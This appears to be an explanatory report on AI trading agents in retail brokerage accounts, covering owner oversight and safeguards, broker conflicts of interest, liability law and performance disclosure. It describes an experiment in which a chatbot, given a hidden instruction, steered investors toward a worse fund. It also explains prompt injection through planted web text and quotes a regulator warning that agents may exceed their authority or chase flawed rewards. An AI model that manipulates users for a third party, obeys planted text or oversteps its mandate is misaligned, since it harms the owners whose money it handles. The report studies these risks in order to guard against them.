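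The ostrich effect suggests that owners will check on their agents less during ordinary losses and resume checking in a crash. A market fall of 5% in a day would bring many owners back to the app, but an agent losing 0.3% a day might not. The effect is modest, though, since an owner who normally checks on half of all days would still check on about 45% of days after a fall.

Ordinary inattention is probably the larger problem. The typical Barclays customer went 8.4 days, or about six trading days, between logins. An agent making 40 trades a day would make 240 in that time. Those records end in 2016, before the broker had a phone app, so people may check more often now. Automation can also increase attention. In research by Bianchi and Brière, cited by Choi and colleagues, robo-advice made members of employee savings plans pay more attention to their investments and trade more. No broker has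 published how often owners of agentic accounts look at them.

### Refusing to hand over decisions

Some people have the opposite problem and won't delegate even when it would help them. *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports two laboratory experiments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, in which participants could hand decisions to an AI agent or to another person. Participants delegated too little to both, even when told that the agent performed better. They were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the person, which suggests that they disliked giving up control more than they distrusted AI.

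Yet people sometimes pay to delegate decisions that nobody could make better. In *Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions*, Freer, Friedman and Weidenholzer (2026) asked about 800 investors to choose between lotteries, or to pay a fee to have an earlier participant choose for them. In the simplest task, both lotteries offered the same prizes at the same odds, so skill could not help. A surprisingly large share of investors delegated anyway. Freer and colleagues think many wanted someone else to blame if the result was bad. Some also chose people who had earned a lot but made poor decisions, much as an owner might choose an agent that won last month's contest.

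How much an owner loses by keeping control depends on what the agent would have done. The agents tested so far have shown no reliable skill at picking stocks, so an owner who picks their own may lose nothing. Overriding a good rule costs more. Suppose an owner tells an agent to hold an index fund through a market fall, but takes fright and sells when their $10,000 holding drops to $8,000. If the fund then rises 15% before they buy back in, they have $8,000 instead of the $9,200 they would have had if they had left the agent alone.

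An owner can make both mistakes with the same agent, ignoring it for months while it trades too much and then overriding it on a day when its instructions were right. Intervening more often is therefore not enough to supervise an agent better.

### Three safeguards for an agent that makes 40 trades a day

Take an agent with a $10,000 account that places 40 orders of $100 each day, or about one every ten minutes while the US market is open. At five basis points per dollar traded, these orders cost $2 a day, or about $500 a year. Now suppose that three things could go wrong:

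- The agent confuses dollars with shares and orders 100 shares at $50 each, spending $5,000 instead of $100.
- From 10 a.m., it keeps buying and selling an option with a wide spread, losing $5 on each order.
- It makes no mistakes of this kind, but none of its 40 trades is worth the cost.

| Safeguard | The $5,000 order | The option trades | 40 pointless trades | If the owner isn't looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
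| Approval of each trade | Blocked if the owner spots it | Blocked if the owner spots them | Fewer trades if the owner refuses some | Nothing happens, including sales that should |
| Notification after each trade | Bought before the owner knows | $75 lost by 12:30 p.m., $180 by 4 p.m. | No change | The agent carries on |
| Hard limits: $200 per order, ten orders a day | Rejected | At most $50 lost in a day | Cost falls to 50 cents a day | The limits still apply |

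*Approval of each trade* requires the most attention. At 30 seconds per order, reviewing 40 orders takes 20 minutes a day, or 84 hours a year. The owner may also refuse more sound trades than mistakes. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants rejected 20.2% of the chatbot's wrong answers and 7.3% of its right ones. Suppose an owner rejects orders at about the same rates, and one order in 40 is a mistake. In a week of 200 orders, the owner would stop one of the five mistakes and refuse 14 sound trades. At the higher rates from the experiment that added payment and feedback, the owner would stop two mistakes and refuse 15 sound trades.

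Owners might spot a trading agent's mistakes more often than people spotted the chatbot's, because a $5,000 order among dozens of $100 orders is more obvious than a wrong answer to a puzzle. But they might also check less carefully, because an agent that is right 39 times out of 40 gives them less reason for suspicion than a chatbot that was wrong half the time.

Even when owners don't read requests carefully, requiring approval has the advantage that an order they ignore never goes through. Someone who answers only five requests a day has cut the agent's trading by almost 90%, perhaps without meaning to. But an unanswered request to sell can leave them holding a falling stock.

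If the owner ignores *notifications*, the agent keeps trading. An owner who didn't look for six trading days could lose $1,080 on the option trades, at $180 a day. Getting forty messages a day is also a good reason to mute them. A single alert when the account has lost an unusual amount would be easier to notice, but the ostrich effect suggests that some owners will avoid opening it. An owner who reads it promptly still has to work out what went wrong and disconnect the agent.

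*Hard limits* need attention mainly when the owner sets them. The broker's software then enforces them whether or not the owner is watching. They are also the only one of the three safeguards that reliably reduces pointless trading, and in this example they cut its cost from about $500 a year to about $125.

Some limits are hard to set well. A rule that pauses the agent after it loses $50 in a day would catch the faulty option trades by about 11:40 a.m., but if the account is fully invested, it would also pause the agent whenever the market fell by 0.5%. Raising the limit to $300 would avoid most of those pauses but miss the option trades, which lose only $180 by the close. A limit on the number of orders better distinguishes the faulty trades from an ordinary market fall, because a market fall doesn't itself add to the order count.

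An agent can also keep losing money while staying within its limits. At $50 a day, the option trades would take 30 trading days to lose $1,500, so the owner needs a second limit that stops the agent when the account falls to, say, $8,500. A cap on orders could block an urgent sale, which the owner can avoid by placing stop-loss orders with the broker in advance. An excited owner can also raise a limit as easily as they set it. A broker could reduce that risk by applying stricter limits immediately but waiting until the next day to loosen them.

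Approvals work better when hard limits cover routine trades. If the broker asked the owner only about orders above $200, this agent might produce one request a month instead of more than 800, and the owner would have a reason to read it. The broker could also test the owner's attention by occasionally showing a faulty order that it would never carry out. It could then tell the owner right away whether they had caught it, which isn't possible with a real trade.

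## Whose interests the agent serves and who answers for losses

The limits an owner sets can stop an agent from making certain trades, but they don't show whether a permitted trade served the owner or someone else. A *conflict of interest* arises when a firm that influences a decision can gain from a result that leaves the owner worse off. A language model doesn't make money for itself, so the conflicts lie with the firms that build, host and supply the agent.

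### Who earns money when an agent trades

| Party | How it earns money | What may pay it more without helping the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Broker | Payment for order flow, interest on loans, subscriptions | More trades, more leverage, options with wide spreads |
| Model developer | Subscriptions or usage charges | More frequent checks, longer analysis |
| Data provider | Monthly fees | Data that a small account can't earn back |
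| Companies and promoters | A higher price for shares they hold | Purchases of those shares at any price |

Some of these gains are small for each customer. An agent that checks the market every five minutes calls the model about 20,000 times a year. At a tenth of a cent per call, the developer receives about $20, compared with 5 cents from an owner whose agent checks once a week.

The broker has a larger conflict of interest, because a customer who buys an index fund and keeps it for 20 years generates almost no payment for order flow. In September, Robinhood announced its built-in agents as part of a range of products for active traders, alongside perpetual futures and contracts on company earnings. Its work to make models less reluctant to trade should also bring in revenue.

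Brokers have reasons to look after their customers, who stop trading if they lose everything and may move more money in if they do well. There is no public evidence that any broker has instructed an agent to trade more than its owner needs, but owners can't check this because they don't see the broker's part of the prompt.

Data providers may influence trades as well as charge for data. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement* says that packs from other companies can add data, tools or instructions that change what the agent does. Robinhood approves each pack but does not independently verify its content. This version of the agreement was written for employees testing the built-in agent before release, so the public terms may differ.

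### How far a chatbot can steer an investor

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) tested what happens when someone instructs a chatbot to promote the worse of two investments. In the online experiment, each investor received 100 units of play money per period for six periods and decided how much to put into an index fund. The researchers converted the final amount into pounds.

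Investors then chose between two providers of the same fund. One charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, and the other charged 6 units and 3%. For someone investing 100 units per period, the first provider leaves (100 − 2) × 0.91 = 89.2 units before any growth, and the second leaves (100 − 6) × 0.97 = 91.2. The second is better for anyone investing at least 67 units per period, and the first is better below that. Because both funds follow the same index, the worse choice pays less however the market moves.

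The chatbot ran on GPT-5 mini. The researchers told it to promote a randomly chosen provider but gave it no arguments to use. In another version, they told investors that the chatbot was the bank's and that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on the investors' choices. Other investors talked to a person who earned a commission if they chose a particular provider.

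| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Person with no professional background required | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Person working as a financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% chose the better fund, so the chatbot moved choices by more than 20 percentage points in one direction and almost 30 in the other. When the researchers asked the same model to find the better provider, without telling it to promote one, it succeeded in 99% of 1,000 tests, so calculation errors don't explain the bad advice.

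Disclosing the bank's interest made no detectable difference. Investors knew that the bank could earn a bonus, but not how large it was or which fund would trigger it. Such a disclosure resembles a general warning in a broker's terms. A message such as "we earn £2.50 if you choose this fund" might work better.

Financial knowledge offered limited protection. Among people investing at least 67 units, who tended to be more financially literate, 87.7% chose the better fund without advice, but fewer than half did when a chatbot promoted the worse one. Some may have initially chosen correctly only because they looked for the lower management fee, which happened to be the right rule for their group. People also hardly noticed being steered towards the worse fund. They rated the neutral chatbot's advice 3.75 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.08 among people steered towards the better fund.

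However, investors had little at stake. If the index grew at its average rate, someone who invested all 100 units would lose about 6 pence by choosing the wrong provider, while the participant playing the bank could earn £2.50. People might check more carefully before investing their savings. The professional advisers were also nearly as effective as the chatbots at promoting the worse fund, and the small difference could be due to chance.

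About a third of investors resisted the bad advice, but an unsupervised agent with the same hidden instruction could buy the worse fund for everyone who uses it. Greubel and colleagues suggest that firms should not recommend a product when an equivalent one always pays at least as much, unless they document a reason specific to the client. Software could apply that test to two index funds, but the test would rarely help with two different stocks because either might do better.

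### False and planted information

People outside the broker can also influence an agent through what it reads. An agent may act on a false news story, as a person might. It is also vulnerable to *prompt injection*, in which someone puts text in a web page or document so that a model treats it as an instruction. Human readers may never see the text, and the same page can reach thousands of agents.

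Criminals already have a motive to manipulate trading agents. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, writes that criminals have been taking over accounts to push up the prices of small companies' shares and thinly traded options. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's own regulator, has seen a notable increase in account takeovers over the past year. Planting information for agents to act on could produce some of the same purchases without a stolen password.

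Owners can reduce the damage by setting limits that nothing the agent reads can change, such as a cap on each position and a ban on very small companies. A broker can also separate the model that reads web pages from the one that can place orders, and pass only checked facts between them. These measures help less against a false story that looks credible, because an agent that bought on it would be following its instructions.

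### When US law requires someone to put the owner first

Under Regulation Best Interest, a federal rule, a broker who recommends a securities transaction or strategy to a retail customer must act in the customer's best interest. This includes considering costs and reasonable alternatives. Greubel and colleagues point out that disclosing a conflict isn't enough to satisfy this duty. In a *self-directed account*, customers choose their own investments, so the broker has normally recommended nothing and the duty doesn't arise.

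The Investment Advisers Act covers people and firms in the business of advising others about securities for pay. They generally have to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or a state, and they owe clients a *fiduciary duty*, which means they must put the client's interests ahead of their own. Brokers don't need to register as advisers if their advice is only incidental to their brokerage business and they receive no special payment for it. In 2019 the SEC explained that a broker with unlimited discretion over a customer's account cannot rely on this exception.

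When a customer connects an outside AI agent to a self-directed account, the broker can argue that it only carries out orders, and the model's developer can argue that it sells general-purpose software and has no arrangement to manage anyone's investments. That leaves the customer responsible for the decision, even if the agent chose the stock while they were asleep.

Robinhood states in its terms for outside agents that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" them, and that the customer assumes all risk for the agents' orders. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) compared the disclosures of Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull, and found that all five place the risk of investment decisions on the customer.

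Federal securities law voids contract terms that waive a firm's duties under it, so a broker that gives a recommendation can't escape the best-interest rule by having the customer agree that it gave none. Brokers also have duties that apply even when they give no advice, such as seeking good prices for customers' orders and supervising their own business.

It is also unclear who would count as the adviser if a regulator decided that an agent was giving advice. In LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), lawyers at Husch Blackwell name the developer, the platform and the company licensing the tool as candidates. They think the SEC may decide this case by case through enforcement, followed by years of litigation.

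Market manipulation raises a different problem, because many of the rules depend on intent. *Spoofing*, for example, means placing an order with the intention of cancelling it before anyone fills it. If an agent starts placing and cancelling orders this way without being told to, regulators may struggle to show who intended it. But the terms for Robinhood's employee testers make the user fully responsible for manipulative trading by the built-in agent, whether or not the user intended it.

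### Whether a built-in agent changes the analysis

A broker has a weaker case for disclaiming responsibility for losses when the agent is its own product. Robinhood chooses which models to offer, supplies the tools and interface, and promotes the agent. Its terms for employee testers call the agent "a first-party experience", but attribute everything it writes to an outside company's language model. They also say that the agent isn't an investment adviser and makes no recommendations.

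That description fits some uses better than others. No regulator appears to have ruled on these products, but existing law suggests that the answer could depend on what the customer delegates:

| How the customer uses the agent | Closest traditional arrangement | Duty that might apply |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a standing rule for it to follow | Giving a broker an order | Carry out the order properly |
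| Approves trades that it proposes | Receiving a broker's recommendation | Regulation Best Interest |
| Gives it an open mandate and turns approvals off | Hiring someone to manage the account | An adviser's fiduciary duty |

Robinhood's best argument is that the customer remains in charge, because under its employee-test terms the agent carries out strategies that the customer configures and authorises. But its September announcement promoted an agent that could "build strategies, and trade on your behalf", and a customer who only types "grow this money" has configured very little of the strategy that the agent builds.

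Robinhood's position that it gives no investment advice or recommendations is easier to defend for Cortex, another assistant in its app. The *Cortex Assistant Disclosure* carries the heading "Not Investment Advice; No Recommendations", and the *Cortex Agreement* describes the customer reviewing the price, quantity and fees before tapping a final confirmation. Robinhood makes much the same claim for an agent that, with approvals off, can trade as often as every minute without showing the customer a quote.

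Robinhood might lose its broker's exception from the law on investment advisers if a regulator treated usage fees for the built-in agent as special payment for advice. Robinhood could answer that the fees cover computing, since it planned to charge the standard rates for the models.

Registration is practical, since robo-advisers in the US already register as investment advisers and Coinbase describes its advice product as registered. It would make it much harder for a firm to claim that nobody was giving advice, though it doesn't guarantee good returns.

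### What regulators and lawmakers have said

SEC Chairman Paul Atkins sees no need for an entirely new set of rules for AI. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, he argues that "firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy", though this is his own view and not a rule. Brokers could dispute what "deploy" covers, because a broker clearly deploys its built-in agent but may deny deploying one that a customer connects.

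FINRA takes a similar approach. Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, writes in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that its rules are meant to be technology neutral and continue to apply when firms use AI. Ruppert also warns that agents may exceed the authority a user meant to give them, and that badly designed rewards could lead them to harm investors.

FINRA's latest oversight report, published on 7 December 2026, suggests keeping detailed activity logs and making clear who can shut an agent down. According to Almazora, it also suggests giving agents no access to trading systems. That suggestion is hardly workable for a retail trading agent and makes more sense for agents that firms use in their own operations. It is not a binding rule.

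Seven House Democrats wanted more specific answers. In a letter of 23 June, published by the Office of Rep. Foster (2026), they asked Atkins 13 questions. These cover:

- whether the SEC had consulted brokers and AI companies, or formally approved any launch
- which safeguards it requires, such as limits on funding and order size, transaction logs and dispute procedures
- whether using an outside agent reduces a broker's duties
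- what liability developers have, and when they or their agents must register
- whether agents must act in the user's best interest and disclose conflicts
- how well the models can comply with securities law, and what rules protect customers' data
- whether the SEC has studied herding, false information and prompt injection
- whether Congress needs to give it more authority

Written answers to the letter were due by 31 July. As of early December, there was no sign of a public reply, or of an enforcement case or arbitration award involving an agentic account. In October, the SEC's director of investment management told advisers not to wait for guidance on AI, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026). That leaves firms to work out how existing duties apply.

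The Democrats also urged the SEC to revisit the issues in a 2023 proposal that would have required brokers and advisers to find conflicts of interest in the technology they use with investors, and to eliminate or neutralise any that put the firm's interests first. Disclosing a conflict would not have been enough, and the persuasion experiment gives some reason to support that stricter standard. Critics objected that the proposal's definition of technology was so broad that it could cover ordinary spreadsheets. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, before these products existed.

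The proposal would probably have covered a broker's built-in agent. It would have done less about an outside agent chosen by the customer, because it regulated the technology that brokers and advisers use. It would not have covered an AI company that was neither a broker nor an adviser.

### The position outside the United States

In the European Union, a chatbot that uses an investor's circumstances to recommend a particular fund would generally be giving regulated investment advice, according to Greubel and colleagues. The firm must check that the advice is suitable and manage its conflicts of interest, whether a person or a program gives the advice. A firm that manages clients' portfolios at its own discretion also needs authorisation to do so. The EU's AI Act adds less protection, because it requires firms to tell people that they are dealing with AI but not whose interests the system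 serves.

The EU has also banned payment for order flow, with the last national exemptions due to end on 30 June 2026. The ban removes one of the main reasons US brokers have to favour frequent trading, though European brokers may still earn fees on each order. The ban doesn't settle who is responsible when a customer connects an outside model.

The UK's Consumer Duty, in force since 2023, requires financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, even when they give no advice. A UK broker would therefore find it harder to deny responsibility for an agent's losses by arguing that it recommended nothing, though the duty does not guarantee refunds for bad trades.

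India has gone furthest in making brokers responsible for automated retail trading. Under rules that its securities regulator, SEBI, issued in February 2025, exchanges must tag algorithmic orders and brokers must handle customers' complaints about them. A provider that sells an algorithm without revealing its logic must register as a research analyst. A language model may count as such an algorithm, since its owner can't inspect or reliably repeat its reasoning, but SEBI wrote these rules with more conventional algorithms in mind.

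### A misread instruction that costs $5,000

AI agents have already made expensive mistakes of this kind. In February 2026, according to Finder, a crypto trading bot called Lobstar Wilde was supposed to send a stranger a small tip but sent its entire holdings, worth about a quarter of a million dollars by the bot's own account. It did this even though its creator had told it to "make no mistakes". The bot had no brokerage account, but a broker's customer could lose money to a smaller error of the same kind.

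Suppose an owner writes, "Buy $500 of call options on chip stocks before they report earnings," meaning $500 in total. Without asking for approval, the agent buys $500 of options on each of 11 companies, and all of them expire worthless. The owner loses $5,500. The misreading caused $5,000 of that loss, since the owner could have lost $500 even if the agent had understood the instruction.

| Legal view | Could the broker be liable? | Could the developer be liable? |
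|---|---|---|
| The broker's terms apply as written | No | The developer's own terms decide |
| Outside agent, no recommendation by the broker | Only if it broke another duty | Possibly, but the claim would be difficult |
| Built-in agent, treated as a recommendation | Yes, if it failed to take reasonable care | Possibly, but the broker is the easier target |
| Built-in agent, treated as managing the account | Yes, and the owner's case is stronger | Possibly, but the broker is the easier target |

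The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) covers up to $500,000 per customer when a broker fails and assets go missing, but it doesn't cover losses from an agent's bad trades in an account at a solvent broker.

With an outside agent, the owner might argue that the broker should never have approved them for options, or that its systems should have stopped the orders. But 11 purchases of $500 look normal, and brokers' checks for mistaken orders mainly catch much larger ones. A claim against the developer would face other obstacles, because the instruction was ambiguous, AI companies' terms usually limit what they will pay, and many US states restrict negligence claims when the only harm is financial.

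With a built-in agent, the owner could cite Atkins's principle that firms answer for the tools they deploy, but a chairman's speech doesn't entitle a customer to compensation. Regulation Best Interest doesn't let customers sue under it directly either, so the owner would probably make related claims in arbitration, which Robinhood's terms require. The owner could argue that a careful broker's agent would have asked whether $500 was the total. Robinhood could reply that the owner gave an unclear instruction and turned off the approvals that would have revealed the mistake. The arbitrators might award part of the loss.

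An adviser's fiduciary duty would give the owner a better case, because an adviser has to understand what a client wants before investing the money. The withdrawn 2023 proposal would probably have made no difference, because a misunderstanding alone isn't a conflict of interest. The exception would be if the owner could show that the firm had designed the agent to choose the interpretation that produced more trades.

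The outcome may depend on the records. Robinhood's employee-test terms provide for logging the user's prompts and the agent's output and actions, so there would be a record of exactly what the owner asked for. The terms also state that a complaint typed into the agent's chat doesn't reach anyone, so the owner has to contact support separately. Even with good records, $5,000 is too little to interest most lawyers, so many owners would have to argue the case themselves or accept the loss.

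## What outcome data and disclosures should be required

Robinhood's published figures on agentic accounts don't include customers' gains or losses, so nobody outside the company can judge whether agents are helping those customers. Regulators already make firms report such results for some other products on which retail investors often lose money. These rules are useful models, although there is little evidence that the reported figures changed what customers do.

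### What existing disclosures have achieved

A *contract for difference* (CFD) pays its holder the change in an asset's price without the holder owning the asset, usually with high leverage. ESMA (2018), the EU's securities markets regulator, ordered CFD sellers to state in their advertising the percentage of their own retail accounts that lose money. It cited findings by national regulators that 74% to 89% of retail CFD accounts typically lose money, with average losses of €1,600 to €29,000 per investor.

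Sellers recalculate the loss percentage every three months, using the previous 12 months. They must include fees and any gains or losses on open positions. They count every account that held a CFD at any point in the year, which makes it harder to leave out customers who lost their money and stopped trading. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA reminds firms of their obligations under CFD product intervention measures* (2026) explains that national versions of the rule probably also cover perpetual futures. A European broker whose AI agents trade them may therefore already have to publish a loss percentage, though not a separate one for agents.

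We can't isolate the warning's effect, because the same order capped leverage and stopped customers from losing more than the money in their account. A slightly smaller share of accounts made a profit in August 2018, just after the rules began, than in August 2017. ESMA attributed this mainly to the cryptocurrency boom in August 2017, according to LeapRate's *ESMA admits*. *The Effect of Risk Warning Content for Contract for Difference Products* (Mullett, Smart and Stewart, 2018), an experiment with UK internet users, found that a new web-page warning improved people's understanding on two of three measures, but it didn't test whether anyone traded less. At large brokers serving UK customers, the published share of accounts that lose money still ranges from about 68% at IG and CMC Markets to more than 81% at Swissquote, according to Pound Sterling Live's *Even at Major UK Brokers, Most CFD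 Accounts Lost Money, Report Finds*.

India's warning is harder to miss. Studycafe's *SEBI Study Reveals Rs 1 Lakh Crore F&O Trading Losses* reports that brokers there must show customers a risk disclosure at login that covers at least half the screen. Bank of America's *Risk Disclosures on Derivatives* reproduces the warning that "9 out of 10 individual traders" in stock futures and options made net losses, a finding from a study published by the regulator, SEBI, in January 2023.

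The number of individuals trading these products nevertheless rose from 6.7 million in the year to March 2023 to 10.6 million two years later. It then fell to 8.8 million in the year to March 2026, after SEBI restricted weekly options and raised the minimum contract size, and the government raised the tax on trades. Patankar and Rath (2026), in *Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)*, report that 87.7% of individuals lost money that year, compared with 90.9% the year before. They don't claim that the new limits caused either change. The earlier growth also doesn't prove that the warning was useless, since even more people might have started trading without it.

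US dealers in foreign currency must calculate the share of their retail accounts that are profitable every quarter. tastyfx's *FDM public and risk disclosures* lists 36% of 7,956 accounts as profitable in the first quarter of 2025 and 29% of 8,558 in the second. According to the summary on OMB.report, the rule covers only "non-discretionary" accounts, in which the firm doesn't make the decisions. If a regulator copied this wording for AI agents and then decided that a broker's built-in agent exercises discretion, the calculation would leave out the accounts with the least human control.

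For ordinary US shares, the SEC's Rule 605 requires firms to publish standard statistics on how quickly and at what prices they fill orders. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) describes an extension of the rule to brokers with at least 100,000 customer accounts, and the SEC later moved the compliance date to 1 August 2026, according to Regulatory Compliance Watch's *Extension of Compliance Date for Disclosure of Order Execution Information*. Each firm must also post a free online summary in a standard, machine-readable format, as the SEC's *2025 Order Execution Summary (OES) Data Report* (2025) explains. The common format would be worth copying for AI agents. But these reports cover only how well orders are filled, so an agent that makes 40 pointless trades a day would look good in them if it got excellent prices.

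### What a report on agentic accounts should contain

A broker could publish these figures every quarter, covering the previous 12 months:

| Figure | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Net return | Median, average, and the results that mark off the worst and best tenth of accounts |
| Shortfalls | Share of accounts that lost money, that trailed an index fund and that trailed a savings account |
| Trading | Turnover and number of orders, median and highest tenth |
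| Leverage | Median and highest tenth, plus the number of positions closed by force |
| Largest fall | Biggest drop from an account's peak, median and worst tenth |
| Model and data charges | Dollars per account and percentage of the balance |

The share of accounts losing money works well as a measure for CFDs, but it can mislead for shares. If the market rises 20% in a year, nearly every account may gain while most trail an index fund. If it falls 20%, nearly every account may lose even if the agents did better than their owners would have. The table therefore also compares accounts with an index fund and with savings.

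The return should be *money-weighted*, which means that it gives more weight to periods when the owner had more money in the account. Suppose an owner deposits $1,000 and the agent gains 50% in six months. Impressed, the owner adds $8,500, which brings the balance to $10,000, and the agent then loses 20%. A chart of the agent's performance would show a gain of 20% for the year (1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2), but the owner put in $9,500 and has $8,000 left. The money-weighted return is the constant rate r, here per half-year, that would have produced the same final balance:

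1,000 × (1 + r)² + 8,500 × (1 + r) = 8,000

This gives r = −14.5% per half-year, or about −27% for the year. The difference matters for agentic accounts because many owners start with a small amount and will probably add more if the first months go well.

The data should also include gains and losses on positions that are still open. Patankar and Rath include only realised gains and losses, which makes little difference for options that expire within a week. For shares, this would overstate the returns of anyone who sells winners and keeps losers. If people do this more than their agents, realised results alone would make the agents look worse by comparison than they are.

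Some costs are hard for a broker to see. It doesn't know each customer's tax rate, so it would have to report returns before tax and separately state how much of the gain came from shares held for less than a year. It also doesn't know what a customer with an outside agent pays the model's developer. In a test from *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, the same 416 decisions cost $8.25 with one model and $203.61 with another. At those prices, ten decisions every trading day would cost about $50 a year with the first model and $1,230 with the second. A broker could ask developers for typical charges or publish an estimate based on how often each agent connects.

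Results also need to be split by model and by degree of delegation. Each order needs a label showing its degree of delegation, because a customer can switch approvals off during the year. Four labels would be enough: orders the customer placed, orders the agent proposed and the customer approved, orders the agent placed under a standing rule, and orders the agent placed under an open mandate.

India's data show the problem with a cruder label. Patankar and Rath counted anyone who placed at least one algorithmic order in a year as an algorithmic trader. These traders made up 15% of individuals in the year to March 2026, and over two years they accounted for about 30% of individuals' losses before costs. But the group includes people whose broker's software automatically closed their positions near the end of the day, so we can learn little from these figures about people who chose to use an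 algorithm. The order tags in SEBI's 2025 rules for retail algorithms could help separate the two if they showed who had made the decision.

### Ten accounts with an average gain of 5%

Suppose ten customers each put $1,000 into an agentic account for a year. Two give up and close their accounts early.

| Account | How the owner used the agent | Gain or loss | Open at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
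| A | Open mandate | +$1,600 | Yes |
| B | Standing rule | +$250 | Yes |
| C | Standing rule | +$60 | Yes |
| D | Standing rule | −$40 | Yes |
| E | Standing rule | −$60 | Yes |
| F | Open mandate | −$90 | Yes |
| G | Open mandate | −$120 | Yes |
| H | Open mandate | −$150 | Yes |
| I | Open mandate | −$350 | No |
| J | Open mandate | −$600 | No |

Together, the ten accounts grew from $10,000 to $10,500, but seven of them lost money. If savings accounts paid 4% and an index fund returned 10%, only three accounts beat savings and only two beat the fund. The nine accounts other than A lost a combined 12%.

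| Accounts included | Average | Median | Lost money |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | +5.0% | −7.5% | 7 of 10 |
| Open at the end of the year | +18.1% | −5.0% | 5 of 8 |
| Standing rule | +5.3% | +1.0% | 2 of 4 |
| Open mandate | +4.8% | −13.5% | 5 of 6 |

A broker could accurately advertise an average gain of 18% for its current customers. Accounts with standing rules and accounts with open mandates have almost the same average, but a typical owner with a standing rule roughly broke even, while a typical owner with an open mandate lost $135. Ten accounts are far too few to conclude anything about either type.

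### Why simple comparisons mislead

Even a complete report of this kind wouldn't show how the agents affected returns. If agentic accounts did three percentage points worse than ordinary ones, that might be because people who like risky stocks were the first to open them. The error can also make agents look better than they are. Someone who usually earns 5% a year might try an agent after losing 20% in a year. If they then earn their usual 5%, their return improves by 25 percentage points, even if the agent made no difference.

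Customers who leave also change the results. About 4.6 million of the people who traded Indian derivatives in the year to March 2025 didn't trade the following year, and participation fell most among the smallest traders. The share of individuals losing money dropped three percentage points, but the average net loss per person rose 2%, to about ₹117,000. We can't tell from these totals alone whether anyone who stayed became a better trader.

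A *difference-in-differences* calculation removes some of these problems. It compares the change in one group with the change in a similar group over the same period:

effect = (A₂ − A₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

Here A is the average result for customers who got access to an agent, C is the average for customers who didn't, and 1 and 2 mean before and after. The result should cover all the money a customer has at the broker, since an agent might improve one account while the customer trades more in another.

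In March 2021, Australia's financial regulator, ASIC, limited leverage on contracts for difference (CFDs) for retail clients but not for "wholesale" clients, who are supposed to be wealthier or more experienced. According to ASIC's *Response to submissions on CP 348* (2022), the share of retail accounts losing money in a quarter fell from an average of 64% in the year before the change to 54% in the six months after. For wholesale accounts, it rose from 62% to 65%. Using wholesale accounts as the comparison group, the estimated effect on retail accounts is (54 − 64) − (65 − 62) = −13 percentage points, compared with −10 from the retail figures alone.

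This calculation assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the limits, and that the mix of clients in each group stayed the same. But the mix changed. The number of active retail accounts halved, largely because foreign clients left, while the number of wholesale accounts grew. If the foreign clients had been more likely to lose money than those who stayed, the percentage of retail accounts losing money would have fallen even if the remaining clients did no better.

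#### Designs that would isolate the agent's effect

A broker could avoid most of this by choosing at random who gets access first. In a *staggered rollout*, half the customers might get agents in January and half in July, and the difference between the groups' results before July would show the effect of access. Random choice matters because if the broker launched on iPhones first, for example, the difference could also reflect how iPhone and Android owners invest.

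The difficulty is that few customers use agents. Suppose using one raises a customer's overall return by two percentage points a year, and annual returns have a standard deviation of 30 points across customers. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need roughly:

customers = 2 × (2.8 × 30 / (2 × share who use the agent))²

| Share of the group with access who use the agent | Customers needed in each group |
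|---|---|
| 0.5% | 141 million |
| 10% | 353,000 |
| 100% | 3,500 |

At the September adoption rate of about 0.5%, even Robinhood's 29 million customers would be far too few for a trial. A trial should instead choose at random among people who have already asked for an agent. Public admitted its first customers from a waitlist, and admitting them in random order would have made the launch an experiment with almost no extra effort. The result would apply only to people keen enough to join a waitlist, and some of those still waiting might connect an agent at another broker. A trial could detect a change in turnover with fewer customers, because turnover depends much less on luck than returns do.

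*Random default settings* would show which defaults leave owners with more money, though not whether owners would have done better without an agent. A broker could start half of its new agentic accounts with a limit of ten orders a day and half with a limit of 40, let owners change the limit, and compare the two groups after a year.

Where a broker has already given everyone access, researchers can *match* each user with a non-user of similar age, balance, turnover and past returns. This is the cheapest method and the least convincing, because records don't show why a customer opened an agentic account. One of two customers with identical records might open an account out of excitement about AI stocks, which would affect their trading with or without the agent. Researchers can at least check whether the matched pairs had similar results in an earlier year not used for matching. Baldinger's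 comparison of earlier and later adopters at Mezzi is stronger than simple matching, but customers still chose when to adopt the assistant.

### What customers, researchers, regulators and courts need

Before opening an account, a customer needs perhaps three figures: the share of accounts that trailed an index fund, the median result in dollars and the typical yearly charge for the model. After that, their own results are more useful than anyone else's. A personal statement could show their deposits, their current balance, the amount of each charge and what the same deposits would now be worth in an index fund.

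Researchers need daily balances, deposits, orders and settings for every agentic account, with names removed, and the same data for customers who didn't use an agent. They also need the date each customer got access, or they can't use a staggered rollout. They should follow some of the production study's rules for analysing such data, such as treating trades made on the same day as related, because the same market moves affect all of them. In that study, ignoring this made the margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow.

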